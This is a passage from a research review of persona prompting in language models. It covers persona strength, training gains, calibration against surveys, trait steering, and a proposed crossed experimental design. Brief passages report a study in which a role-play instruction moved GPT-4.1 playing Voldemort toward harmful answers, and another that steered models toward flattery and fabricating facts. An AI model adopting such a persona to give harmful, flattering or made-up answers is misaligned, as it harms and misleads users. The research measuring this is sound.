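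When Qwen-2.5-14B played a weak mathematics student, the method lowered its accuracy from 91% at ordinary strength to 31.5% with *α* = 1 and 11% with *α* = 2. When it played a strong student, its accuracy fell from 92.5% to 90% and then 75.5%. The weak student's large drop at *α* = 1 is therefore not just general damage to the model's abilities, though some of the drop at *α* = 2 may be. The persona was already affecting the scores at ordinary strength, but usually too weakly to change the answer.

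Dong and colleagues also had five open models write essays as people of different ages, using a short and a detailed version of each persona. They estimated each essay's school grade level with the Flesch–Kincaid formula, which is based on sentence and word length. The models tended to write text that was too hard for the persona. Dong and colleagues call this overshooting, but relative to a default of educated adult prose, the models undershot because they didn't simplify their writing enough.

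For an 18-year-old, the target was grade 12.

| Model | Short, *α* = 0 | Short, *α* = 1 | Short, *α* = 2 | Detailed, *α* = 0 | Detailed, *α* = 1 | Detailed, *α* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.2 | 13.8 | 12.9 | 12.1 | 8.7 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 15.9 | 14.1 | 12.2 | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 15.8 | 13.9 | 12.0 | 12.2 | 9.0 | 8.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.7 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 11.3 | 9.6 | 9.3 |
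| Olmo-3.1-32B | 14.5 | 14.3 | 13.6 | 12.0 | 10.4 | 10.4 |

At ordinary strength, the detailed persona came closer to the target than the short one in every model, and only Llama went noticeably past it, by 0.7 of a grade. When the researchers increased the strength (*α* = 1), the detailed persona, which had nearly reached the target, overshot in all five models, by 1.6 to 3.3 grades. The short persona had stopped well before the target, so the increase brought it closer, though it still undershot. Detail therefore led to overshoot in these tests, but mostly at the higher strength.

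The size of the overshoot depends on the readability formula. Dong and colleagues also used the Gunning fog index, which counts words of three or more syllables. On that index, essays written with the detailed 18-year-old persona were never more than 1.5 grades below the target, and Olmo's stayed above it at every strength. With *α* = 2, the detailed persona was closer to the target than the short one in all five models, whereas on Flesch–Kincaid it was farther away in four of them. The researchers set both targets by assigning a grade level to an age, not by measuring what real 18-year-olds write.

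Six-year-olds were much harder to imitate. The target was grade 2, but even the simplest essays, Llama's, were at about grade 4. The detailed persona produced simpler text than the short one in every model and at every strength. Adding detail and raising the strength both helped here because the default was so far from the target that neither could overshoot it.

Neither readability formula can show whether the model copied the detailed personas or amplified its own priors. Essays could become simpler because the model followed the description of a teenager or because the added detail strengthened its assumptions about how teenagers write. The two explanations predict different results for a persona such as an 18-year-old who writes like a law professor. Its essays should become harder to read if the model follows the description and easier if it relies on its assumptions about age.

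## Whether training strengthens persona effects

Dong and colleagues manually increased the strength of a persona prompt. Training a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into an assistant may have a similar effect. A researcher could correct for this with a single adjustment if training multiplies every persona effect by the same number, but would need a separate adjustment for each attribute if training strengthens some and weakens others.

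### Measuring the effect of one attribute

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measured persona effects before and after training. They gave a model two prompts that asked the same question and differed in one attribute, then compared its preference between two answers, A and B. They expressed the preference in log odds:

*z* = ln(P(A) / P(B))

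Log odds are 0 when both answers are equally likely and positive when A is more likely. The attribute's effect is the log odds with one value of the attribute minus the log odds with the other.

In an invented example, answer A is that divorce should be harder to get. Before training, the model chooses A 50% of the time for a persona who never goes to church and 75% of the time for one who goes to Mass every Sunday. The log odds are ln(50/50) = 0 and ln(75/25) = 1.10, so the effect of churchgoing is the difference, 1.10. After training, the model chooses A 25% of the time for the first persona and still 75% for the second. The log odds are now −1.10 and 1.10, so the effect is 2.20. The gain is 2.20 / 1.10 = 2.

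Log odds are useful here because the same effect changes a probability less when it is near 0% or 100%. An effect of 1.10 raises a model's probability from 50% to 75%, but only from 90% to 96%.

To estimate one gain from many questions, the researchers chose the multiplier *g* that best predicts the effects after training (*y*) from the effects before it (*x*). Leaving out the weights that balance the topics, this is

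*g* = Σ *xy* / Σ *x*²

They did this for 57 attributes, from age, gender and country to risk tolerance, sleep quality and a pottery hobby. They combined each attribute with three tasks, which were giving opinions, making decisions and judging other people's behavior, for a total of 171 combinations. They fitted the gains on 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones. They used seven pairs of checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of its training, all from open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

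### One multiplier or many

After training, the average persona effect was between 0.76 and 4.96 times its size in the base model, depending on the pair. Training can also weaken persona effects, as it did when Dierking and colleagues trained models to favor one side. The size of a typical effect differed greatly between trained models. It was 1.72 in OLMo-3, enough to move an answer from 30% to 70%, and 6.68 in Qwen2.5, enough to move it from 3% to 97%.

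These averages hide differences between attributes. In OLMo-3, supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses) strengthened persona effects in 157 of the 171 combinations, but the effect of gender shrank in all three tasks. Perhaps the example responses treated men and women much alike, but the study doesn't test this.

Even so, a single multiplier is a fair approximation. On the new questions, it accounted for 62 to 79% of the squared size of the effects. Giving each combination its own multiplier improved the predictions significantly only in OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5, and the improvements were small. In OLMo-3, the typical error fell from 1.054 to 1.010. Most of the error left by the single multiplier must therefore vary from question to question.

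Two successive stages of OLMo-3's training changed persona effects by similar amounts overall, but in different ways. The first was supervised fine-tuning, and the second was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. DPO mostly made the effects stronger, by a factor of 1.8. Multiplying every effect by a single number accounts for 73% of the change during DPO, measured by squared differences, but only 3% of the change during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning mostly changed the relative sizes of the effects across attributes and questions.

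*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) concludes that the base model already contains a persona and that later training "only tunes its volume". This description fits the DPO stage better than the fine-tuning stage. However, the paper studies internal directions for character traits such as evil, which DPO mostly suppressed, not responses to a described attribute.

The attributes that training strengthens most also seem to differ between models. Zhou and colleagues tried to predict one model's effects from another model's pattern of gains, adjusted for overall strength. In 40 of 42 cases, this was less accurate than using a single multiplier fitted to the model itself.

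Prompt wording can also change the strength of persona effects. In the trained version of Qwen3, the effects measured with one wording accounted for 28% of the squared size of the effects measured with another. Multiplying all of the first wording's effects by the same number raised this to 81%.

### What a larger effect can mean

A gain above 1 doesn't show whether the model copies the persona text more closely or relies more on its priors. The model might also have become more confident about everything. If training doubles all of a model's log odds, it doubles every persona effect, including those of irrelevant details. This may be part of what happened in OLMo-3. Only 14 of the 171 combinations were exceptions, so the effects of most hobbies, meal habits and sleep problems must have grown stronger. But a general rise in confidence can't explain why the effect of gender shrank.

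These gains are also differences between stages of training, not between short and long descriptions. Zhou and colleagues tested specificity more directly by inserting or changing a single trait in a long synthetic profile. In the base models, the trait had only 2 to 10% of the effect it had alone. In the three trained Qwen models, it had roughly 9 to 13%. A detail therefore has much less effect when it is one of many, although the whole profile could still have a large effect. The experiment can't separate the influence of the other details from that of the prompt's length or the trait's position in it.

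### Stronger effects and the fit to human answers

In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues compared answers from checkpoints in eight model families with Americans' survey answers, broken down by age and sex. They selected the checkpoint whose answers differed most between groups and the one whose answers best matched people's, then measured how much worse the first did on new questions.

Their measure of error is cross entropy. If a share *h* of a group says yes and the model gives yes a probability of *p*, then

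loss = −*h* ln *p* − (1 − *h*) ln(1 − *p*)

When 60% of a group answer yes, a model that assigns yes a probability of 60% has an average log loss of 0.67. A model that assigns 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that assigns 95% has a loss of 1.23. A model that is too confident in the majority answer can therefore have a much higher loss than one that assigns 50% to each answer.

In six of the eight families, the more responsive checkpoint fit people's answers less well. The extra loss was largest in Qwen2.5, at 1.26 for age and sex and 1.41 for eleven characteristics. That is about twice the total loss from answering 50% to every question. In Qwen3.5, both methods selected the same checkpoint, and the result for Mistral was inconclusive.

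The trained checkpoint was always the more responsive one, so something else that training changed could have caused the extra loss. The test doesn't show that responsiveness itself makes answers worse.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in three pairs of base and trained models, two of them larger, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The models answered 59 economic questions in their own words as members of six groups, such as Democrats, Protestants and people with high incomes. The differences between groups were about 70% of their size among real people in the base models, and about twice their real size in the trained models.

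The base models also better reproduced which groups differ most, with correlations to the human pattern of 0.61 to 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 for the trained models. However, these correlations are based on only 15 pairs of groups, and the largest model's were nearly equal before and after training (0.61 and 0.59). Repetitive answers may cause part of the exaggeration. If a model nearly always gives one answer for Democrats and another for Republicans, the two groups will look as different as possible.

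Yet when the researchers asked for a group's whole distribution of answers at once, the trained models did better in two of the three pairs, so training evidently hadn't removed the models' information about the groups. Similarly, most of Wedgwood and colleagues' models did better when predicting a person's answer than when playing the person. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) also reports that base models predict people more accurately, and with less stereotyping, than trained assistants playing personas.

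### Errors of strength and errors of content

Zhou and colleagues then corrected each checkpoint with temperature calibration, dividing all its log odds by a single number, the temperature, fitted to human answers. This reduced the extra loss from choosing the more responsive checkpoint to at most 0.005 in all eight families. A temperature above 1 pulls every answer towards 50%, whereas the correction by Abels and colleagues preserves the average answer.

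In an invented example of what this can and can't fix, two models answer a yes-or-no question as younger and older people, and the temperature is 7.3.

| Share answering yes | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 40% |
| First model | 95% | 5% |
| First model, calibrated | 60% | 40% |
| Second model | 5% | 95% |
| Second model, calibrated | 40% | 60% |

The first model correctly predicts that younger people say yes more often but exaggerates the difference. This is an error of strength, and dividing by a temperature of 7.3 corrects it completely. The second model makes an error of content, because it predicts that the wrong group says yes more often. No temperature can correct the order, since dividing two numbers by the same positive number never changes which is larger. Calibration can at best move both answers close to 50%. Correcting the order would require information about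 people that the model lacks or doesn't use.

To count errors of content, Zhou and colleagues looked at differences by religious attendance, marital status, volunteering and whether people live in a metropolitan area. They split the survey respondents in half and picked 141 differences that were clear in the first half. In the second half, 95% of these differences had the same direction. The seven trained models got the direction right in only 57 to 70% of cases, where guessing would get 50%, and three weren't detectably better than guessing. The test didn't include differences by party or ideology, where the models might do better.

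The base models already made these errors before training, and were right in 54 to 70% of cases. Only Llama-3.1 changed significantly with training, improving from 53.5% to 69.5%. Even after calibration, the trained models had closed only 12 to 29% of the gap between answering 50% to everything and matching people exactly.

The success of calibration doesn't prove that the persona effects were too strong, because a temperature also shrinks the part of the answer that is the same for every group. If a model says yes 99% of the time for everyone when only 60% of people do, calibration will improve its score even though the persona has no effect. Trained models are often overconfident in this way. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average, but raised calibration error, the mismatch between a model's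 confidence and how often it is right, by 13.1%.

### Requesting a trait by degree

The simplest way for a researcher to set the strength of a trait directly is to put a number in the prompt, such as 70 out of 100 for openness. Cho and Cheong (2025), in *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts*, found that questionnaire scores usually rose with the requested numbers, with most correlations above 0.85. The correlation also depended on the wording. For openness in Llama 3 8B, it was 0.49 with a simple description of the trait and 0.82 with a more specific one. Even a high correlation doesn't mean that the model reaches the requested level.

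Cho, Kim and Cheong (*FATE-5*, 2026) measured how far actual scores were from requested ones. They compared number prompts, activation steering (which changes a model's internal state as it writes), and their own method, which trains a string of numerical inputs to replace words. The table gives the typical error on a 100-point scale.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | OLMo-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
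| Always scoring 50 | 28.9 | 28.9 | 28.9 |
| Numbers in the prompt | 20.7 | 18.0 | 25.4 |
| Activation steering | 28.8 | 28.6 | 26.8 |
| Trained inputs | 10.5 | 8.9 | 12.4 |

Steering was hardly better than ignoring the request, so avoiding words isn't enough to make the strength accurate. The trained inputs had an advantage because Cho and colleagues had trained them on two other personality questionnaires. They produced the training answers by applying the scoring key in reverse, so a persona with a score of 75 on a trait gave the same fairly strong answer to every item about it, while real people with that score answer less uniformly.

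Steering may have performed poorly partly because its strength setting has no fixed meaning. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), trait expression peaked at moderate settings and then declined, while the text became steadily less coherent.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) solved this in *Persona Dosing* by first measuring how the trait score changes with steering strength. They trained a controller that steers a model according to a short description of a trait. They then tried 13 strengths on ten questions, had GPT-4.1-mini score the trait in each answer from 0 to 100, and fitted a rising curve to the average scores. To target a score of 60, they read the required strength off the curve and tested it on ten new questions.

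When Jin and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for flattery and eager agreement at levels of 20, 40, 60 and 80, the average scores were 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5. Across seven traits and three models, the average error was between 4.7 and 6.2 points. This includes only requests within the range of the measured curve, which were 22 of 28 for Llama, 20 of 28 for Qwen and 14 of 28 for Gemma. Some errors were much larger, as when a request for 80 on making up facts produced a score of 61.3 in Qwen.

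The curves relating strength to score differ between models and change with training. After Qwen's controller was trained further, the strength needed for a flattery score of 60 fell from 1.49 to 0.87, so the researchers had to measure the curve again.

This is good evidence that a researcher can get a model to match a requested intensity without describing it in words, at least on average over many answers. But the scale comes from a model's judgments, and the study has no target based on human answers. To use the method for Marta's traditionalism, a researcher would first have to score real women's answers on the same scale to find out what level to request.

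## How to design a test that separates the explanations

Liu and colleagues came close to a decisive test by giving models the same stance with a matching group, a conflicting group or no group. But they didn't measure what the models would predict for each group, or how real people with each combination of group and stance answer. A fuller protocol would include both measurements and a test of the effect of lengthening a description without adding opinions.

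### The nine basic conditions

Suppose again that the question is how much people should respect authority, on a scale from 0 to 100. The experimenter combines three group labels ("retired army officer", "art student" and no label) with three value texts (a strong belief in respecting authority, serious doubts about it, and no text). Models probably expect the belief from an officer and the doubts from an art student, so each of the two texts appears once with a matching label, once with a mismatched label and once alone. With 20 questions and 5 wordings of each prompt, there are 3 × 3 × 20 × 5 = 900 prompts per model, not counting repeats.

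The table gives invented predictions for one question. The default answer is 40, and the group expectation is the answer the model predicts for people who fit the whole description. The last two columns come from the earlier formulas, with a weight of 0.9 for copying and a gain of 1.2 for amplification.

| Label | Value text | Stated position | Group expectation | Copying | Amplified group expectation |
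|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | – | – | 40 | 40 |
| Officer | None | – | 70 | 40 | 76 |
| Student | None | – | 20 | 40 | 16 |
| None | Belief | 80 | 65 | 76 | 70 |
| None | Doubts | 10 | 25 | 13 | 22 |
| Officer | Belief | 80 | 75 | 76 | 82 |
| Officer | Doubts | 10 | 50 | 13 | 52 |
| Student | Belief | 80 | 55 | 76 | 58 |
| Student | Doubts | 10 | 15 | 13 | 10 |

The officer who believes in authority is almost useless for telling the explanations apart, because the two predictions differ by only 6 points, compared with 39 for the officer with doubts. The conditions with only a label give the model no described values to copy, so any movement away from 40 must come from what it associates with the group. The conditions with only a value text show how strongly the model follows the text without a label.

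These nine conditions can't show whether added detail strengthens a group expectation, because the only detail they add is an opinion. That takes six more conditions:

- each label with about 60 words of facts that are typical of the group but imply no opinion, such as an officer's years of service and the garrison town they live in
- each label with 60 words of filler, such as the opening hours of a library
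- each value text with the same filler

The versions with typical facts and with filler add 600 prompts. If typical facts push the model's answer further past the group expectation and filler doesn't, the detail is amplifying that expectation, and copying can't explain the shift.

### Choosing the groups and questions

Surveys include too few officers and art students to provide a target, so it is more practical to use groups that a large survey covers well. The European Social Survey, for instance, records how often people attend religious services and how they answer the 21 Schwartz items. A researcher could compare weekly churchgoers with people who never attend, and base the value text on an answer that some of them gave, such as that following rules is "very much like me". Using details from real respondents also avoids the drift that Li and colleagues found when models wrote the personas.

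The mismatched combination must not be too rare. If only one churchgoer in twenty rejects following rules, the researcher needs 2,000 churchgoers to find 100 who reject it.

The 20 questions should differ in how closely they relate to the value text. Ten could be about issues the text has some bearing on, five about issues it doesn't address but on which the group has a reputation, such as immigration, and five about neither. If the value text changes the answers to the second set, the model is probably stereotyping people who hold that value. Changes on the last five would suggest that the prompt disturbs the model's answers in general.

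None of the questions should restate the value text, because the model could then answer by matching sentences. In *Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz’s Basic Human Values in Large Language Models*, Hyland, Newsham and Prince wrote 20 value personas for GPT-4o-mini, one affirming and one rejecting each of Schwartz's ten values. They gave each persona the 57-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire 300 times. Every affirming persona scored higher on its own value than a neutral persona did, and every rejecting persona scored lower. The model can evidently follow a value instruction in both directions, but the prompts name the values that the questionnaire measures, as in Yehudai and colleagues' study, so the result may only reflect sentence matching.

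Finally, about half of the questions should have default answers above the middle of the scale and half below it, with few close to either end. If all the defaults were on one side, amplifying the default would look like a general tendency to give low or high answers. If the model's estimate of the average for officers is already 97, its answers have little room to go past that estimate.

### Measuring each quantity separately

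The experimenter measures the model's default answer with no persona, and also measures it with a minimal persona, as Abels and colleagues did. Hyland and colleagues' "neutral individual" is an example of a minimal persona. The difference between the two results is the effect of role-play without any description.

The group expectation comes from third-person predictions like those in Wedgwood and colleagues' study. The experimenter has to collect them in separate conversations for every condition, because a value text can change what the model expects. The 14 conditions with a persona require 1,400 more prompts, but the experimenter can ask for the whole distribution of answers in each prompt, so each needs fewer repeats.

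Independent human raters supply the stated position. They read only the value text, without the label, and mark the answer it implies if taken literally, or mark that it implies no answer. The researcher should not ask them how such a person would answer, since that would measure the raters' own stereotypes. The researcher should also drop any question on which the raters disagree widely.

The target is the average answer of people who belong to the group and endorse the value text. If their answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of the average is 3 points with 100 people and about 5.5 points with 30.

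These people should report their own views, not what they think their community believes. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) collected both from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and found that the two differed. When language models simulated members of these communities, the models' value profiles were usually closer to what people thought their community valued than to what people valued themselves. If a researcher used these perceived values as the target, a model that repeated common beliefs about a group would look more accurate than it is.

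### Fitting the weights

With these measurements, the experimenter can fit one equation to the answers from all the persona conditions:

answer − *d* = *a*(*s* − *d*) + *b*(*v* − *d*) + *c*(*d* − 50)

As before, *d* is the default answer, *s* the group expectation and *v* the stated position. The experimenter leaves out the *v* term when the condition has no value text or when the raters said that the text implies nothing about the question.

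The weight *a* measures how much the answers follow the group expectation, and *b* how much they follow the stated position. The weight *c* measures how far a persona pushes the model's default away from the middle of the scale. The copying column in the table corresponds to *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.9, and the amplification column to *a* = 1.2 and *b* = 0. A model that amplified its default might have *c* = 0.5, which would turn a default of 40 into 35. If the answers stay near a strong default, *a* and *b* will both be small.

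Real models will probably show a mixture. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.5, the officer with doubts would answer 40 + 5 − 15 = 30, which is between the two pure predictions.

A large *b* is an error only if the model follows the text more closely than people do, since people who value authority answer differently from people who don't. Suppose real officers average 60 if they believe in authority and 40 if they doubt it. The stated position differs by 70 points between the two texts, so people's answers change by 20/70, or 0.29 points per point of change in the text. A copying model's answers change by 63 points, from 76 to 13, or 0.9 per point, about three times the human figure.

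The equation has two weaknesses. First, the group expectation and the stated position tend to rise and fall together, and if they are equal in every condition, no fit can separate *a* from *b*. The label-only conditions help, but the result is still inconclusive if the two are nearly identical whenever there is a text. Second, the default appears on both sides of the equation, so a chance error in measuring it would create a false relationship between them. The experimenter can avoid this by measuring the default twice and using one measurement on each side. For yes-or-no questions, the experimenter should use log odds.

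### Controls

| Control | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Filler as long as the real detail | Mistaking an effect of length for an effect of content |
| Label and value text in both orders, at different distances from the question | Mistaking extra weight on the last line for copying |
| Five wordings of the persona | Treating the effect of one phrasing as a property of the model |
| Value text in several degrees, from mild to strong | Mistaking an all-or-nothing reaction for a proportionate one |
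| Details taken from survey data | Feeding the model's own assumptions back to it |
| Questions that don't restate the text | Mistaking sentence matching for knowledge of people |
| The same role-play instruction with every persona | Mistaking an effect of the instruction for an effect of the description |
| One condition run twice and compared with itself | Mistaking random variation for a persona effect |

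The evidence for using several wordings is especially strong. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) put the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map to twelve models under 30 system prompts. Every prompt told the model to answer as a human being, but the phrasing varied slightly and the tone was neutral, friendly or combative. Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units on the map, but Qwen2.5-3B by no more than 0.11. By comparison, naming the country in Tao and colleagues' study brought GPT-4o an average of 0.85 units closer to the human answers. So in some models, changing the tone can have a larger effect than the personas researchers want to study.

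Nguyen and Ahmad also calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

ratio = (spread across repeated runs + spread across prompt wordings) / spread between models

The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 valid pairs of a model and a question. Persona effects may still be detectable in those cases, because the ratio compares one model with another and applies to single answers, while an experimenter can average over many. The ratio can easily be adapted to the crossed protocol by dividing the noise by the difference between two predictions. If runs vary by 8 points and wordings by 12, the noise adds up to 20 points. The predictions differ by 39 points for the officer with doubts, which gives a ratio of 0.5, and by 6 points for the officer who believes in authority, which gives 3.3.

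The five wordings should change the persona and the instructions but keep the survey question as it was put to human respondents. One of Nguyen and Ahmad's models, AceGPT-7B, sometimes refused to answer how important God is, so they first tried asking about "the role of God". With this wording, the question had the highest median noise ratio of the ten questions, at 1.45. When they went back to the original wording, the median fell to 0.95 and the refusals reappeared.

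Researchers should count refusals separately for each condition. Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts, which they could mistake for perfect stability. In a crossed experiment, refusals would also distort the averages if they were more common when the label and the value text conflict.

Telling the model to role-play can also affect the results. In *Personascope* (2026), Berczi, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4.1 play Lord Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. They scored how fully the model identified as the character and how far its behavior on value-laden prompts moved towards harm, both from 0 to 1. With only the sentence "You are Lord Voldemort", it scored 0.85 on identity and 0.18 on harmful behavior. With an instruction to answer every question in character, it scored 0.99 and 0.64. Three other role-play instructions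 gave similar results. An experimenter who included such an instruction only in the longer personas could easily mistake its effect for an effect of detail.

A value text can also change more than the value it describes. A model that reads that someone respects authority may also assume that the person is older or less educated, which can affect its answers. Kutzner and colleagues call this "user drift". To detect it, the experimenter can ask the model to guess the person's age, education and politics in each condition. If the guesses differ, stating the age and education in every persona will remove part of the problem. Real people who respect authority also differ from others in these ways, so the human comparison group has to match the stated age and education.

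Varying the strength of the value text helps to distinguish a model that copies the text literally from one that adopts a stereotype. If the raters place a mild, a moderate and a strong version at 55, 68 and 80, the copying model's answers should rise in similar steps. The answers of a model that adopts a stereotype will jump at the mildest version and then hardly change, much as GPT-4.1's did in Ferraz and colleagues' bargaining game. To keep the test small, the experimenter could run these versions without a label and on only the ten relevant questions.

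### One question at a time

The experimenter should ask each question in a new conversation. Hyland and colleagues compared several ways of giving GPT-4o-mini the questionnaire without a value persona. Its average score for the importance of a safe and stable society was 1.71 when each item had its own conversation, 2.79 when all 57 items came in one prompt, and 4.28 when they came one after another in the same conversation. The format alone moved the average by about half the length of the six-point answer scale.

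Hyland and colleagues nevertheless put all the items in one prompt, partly because answers to related items were then more consistent. Sixteen of the 19 value scales met their standard for consistency this way, and none did when each item had its own conversation. They conclude that a model needs some context to reason coherently about values. But consistency in this sense means that runs with a high answer to one item also have high answers to related items. When every answer comes from a new conversation with the same prompt, nothing connects the answers within a run, so consistency has to be close to zero. The low scores therefore don't count against separate conversations.

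It is also safer to ask each question in a separate conversation. A model that can see its earlier answers may keep leaning the same way, and the experimenter couldn't tell whether it was following the persona or its own first answer.

### How many answers to collect

In Hyland and colleagues' tests, the average for each value settled after about 150 to 200 runs, and they used 300 to be safe. The crossed protocol can reach 300 answers per question and condition by running each of the five wordings 60 times, for a total of 54,000 answers for the nine basic conditions or 90,000 for all fifteen. The experimenter can control for order without adding answers by putting the label first in half the runs and the value text first in the other half.

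Running each prompt more times reduces the error from random variation between runs, but not the error from the choice of wordings. In the example where runs vary by 8 points and wordings by 12, the average of 300 answers across five wordings has a standard error of about 0.5 points from runs and 12/√5, or 5.4, from wordings. Running each prompt another thousand times would leave the 5.4 unchanged, but using 20 wordings would reduce it to 2.7.

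The experimenter shouldn't treat 300 answers to a few prompts as 300 independent people, because with enough runs almost any difference becomes statistically significant. In Hyland and colleagues' study, changing the questionnaire's wording from gender-neutral to feminine produced significant differences in 8 of the 19 values. Confidence intervals should reflect how much results vary between wordings and between questions, not only between runs.

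Always taking the model's most likely answer can be misleading, even though it avoids variation between runs. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) compared this method with random sampling on 143 World Values Survey questions. When an older Mistral model explained its reasoning before each answer, its mean squared difference from Americans' average answers was 0.022 with sampling and 0.188 with the most likely answer. The sampling figure is about the same as the difference between two Western countries, while the other exceeds the difference of 0.069 between Germany and Iran. Libovický recommends dozens of samples per question.

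### Four results to report separately

A single accuracy score can hide the error the experimenter is looking for, so a good report gives at least four results: the average level of the answers, the order of the groups, the spread within each group and the correlation with individual people's answers.

A model can put two groups in the right order but get their levels wrong, or the reverse. For example, a model that puts officers at 90 and students at 10 may have the order right even though both levels are wrong. If it puts them at 49 and 51 instead, it may be close to both groups' averages but have the order wrong. Yao and colleagues therefore report both the average distance between two value profiles and the correlation between their rankings.

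Researchers also need to report the level for each group, since opposite errors cancel out in an overall average. Kutzner and colleagues recommend choosing the subgroups before seeing any results and reporting the worst subgroup's result along with the average.

Spread needs its own measure because an experimenter can change it without making the answers more accurate. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) reports that raising the temperature made models' answers more varied but did not systematically improve any model's fit to human answers. The simplest measure is the variance of the model's answers divided by the variance of people's answers in the same condition. A ratio far below or far above 1 counts as a failure.

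A model can match human answers on each question and still get the relationships between answers wrong. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of making a small model, Phi-3, answer as ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. One was a persona prompt, and the other was fine-tuning a separate version for each group on text from online forums. On single questions, the fine-tuned versions were closer to the human distributions for eight of the ten groups. The researchers then checked which pairs of questions had answers that rose and fell together across the groups, and compared this pattern with the one in the World Values Survey.

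| | Correlation with the human pattern |
|---|---|
| Shuffled survey answers | −0.004 |
| Fine-tuned versions | 0.090 |
| Persona prompts | 0.158 |
| One half of the survey against the other | 0.999 |

Both methods did badly here, although persona prompts did slightly better. For comparison, the first and last rows show what pure chance and a nearly perfect match would look like. Each correlation between two questions uses only ten group averages, but so do those in the last row, so the small number of groups doesn't explain why both methods did badly.

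Libovický found a similar conflict. The Mistral setup that best matched Americans' average answers gave answers that were much too strongly related to one another. Its pattern of relationships was 1.62 from the American pattern, while no two of the countries were more than 0.95 apart. Llama 3 matched the averages less well but the relationships better, at a distance of 1.29. The models answered all the questions in one conversation, so some of the excess may come from models keeping later answers consistent with earlier ones.

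The nine conditions describe types of people, so the experimenter can't use them to measure the correlation with individuals. That requires personas each based on a single respondent, as in Suchecki and Florès's matched design.

### Why human consistency sets a ceiling

As Ahn and colleagues' analysis showed, some of the variation in people's answers is noise, which no model could predict. If *r* is the correlation between respondents' answers to the same questions a few weeks apart, then

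highest possible correlation with one set of answers = √*r*

This assumes that people's views didn't change between the two surveys. If *r* is 0.61, a model that predicted everyone's stable views exactly would correlate 0.78 with their answers on one occasion. A correlation of 0.50 would then be about 64% of the maximum. The maximum is lower still when the persona contains only part of what makes people differ, as in Suchecki and Florès's data.

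The repeated answers also show how much a simulated person should vary. Kutzner and colleagues argue that a model fails if it is less or more consistent than people. Human answers also depend on context. In a survey experiment they cite, the correlation between people's satisfaction with life in general and with one part of it was 0.32 or 0.67, depending on which question came first. A simulated person whose answers never changed with the order of the questions would not reproduce this effect. The human and simulated surveys therefore have to present the questions in comparable ways. If the model gets each question in a new conversation, its answers are best compared with human answers that earlier questions are unlikely to have influenced.

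### Testing behavior outside the questionnaire

A persona may affect how a model fills in a questionnaire without having the same effect elsewhere, as in Song and colleagues' test with everyday replies. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that moving closer to a country on the cultural map doesn't guarantee appropriate behavior in open-ended tasks. Yao and colleagues found evidence of such a gap when they told general-purpose models to answer as members of a culture, or as people with particular demographic traits. These instructions brought the models' scores on Hofstede's questionnaire closer to the human ones, but didn't consistently bring their priorities closer in open-ended questions about concrete situations.

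People show a gap of this kind too. In the same study, participants ranked the values that mattered to them in particular situations. Their answers to the 21-item Schwartz questionnaire predicted which of two values they would rank higher only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Measurement probably explains some of this weakness, because the questionnaire has only two or three items per value, and a language model had to translate the participants' own choices into Schwartz's categories. But the situation also matters, since conformity ranked above self-direction in questions about law and rights, while self-direction was far ahead in questions about personal life choices. A model that applied one stated value equally to every situation would show the kind of copying the protocol is meant to detect.

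The experimenter should turn some of the 20 questions into requests for advice or descriptions of a dilemma, and give the same tasks to the human comparison group. Raters who don't know the condition can place each reply on the same scale from 0 to 100. Judging only whether a reply is consistent with the stated values isn't enough. When Yao and colleagues had a language model judge whether participants' written responses agreed with their ranked values, it found agreement in 95.3% of cases, and still in 84.5% after the researchers swapped the top two values.

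Berczi and colleagues also show why adopting a character and acting on its values need separate scores. When GPT-4.1 learned to be Voldemort from 32 examples in the prompt, it scored 0.48 on identity but only 0.09 on harmful behavior. However, nearly all of the behavior items measure harmful or misaligned answers, so a model that deeply adopted the character of Marie Curie still scored near zero on behavior. A test of traditional or egalitarian personas would need items on which those values lead to different choices.

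### Reading the results

Before collecting answers, the experimenter should write down the prompts, the weights that will count as support for each explanation, and how close to the target counts as a match. A reasonable rule is to treat *a* as greater than 1 only if its whole confidence interval is above 1. The same caution applies to comparisons between conditions.

| Pattern of results | What it supports |
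|---|---|
| Answers follow the value text with either label, and more closely than people's answers do. Questions that the text doesn't address hardly change. | Copying |
| *a* is above 1 and rises when typical facts without opinions are added, but not when filler is added. | Detail amplifies the group expectation |
| *a* is above 1 with the label alone and stays the same with typical facts. | The model exaggerates the group expectation, but detail isn't the cause |
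| Answers move further from the middle on the side of the default, whatever the label or text, and more so with added detail. | Detail amplifies the default answer |
| *a* and *b* are both small, and answers stop short of the target for groups on both sides of the default. | Default pull |
| The value text has less effect when either label is added, beyond any such interaction among people, and filler doesn't weaken it. | Interference between details |
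| Filler weakens the value text as much as a label does. | An effect of prompt length |
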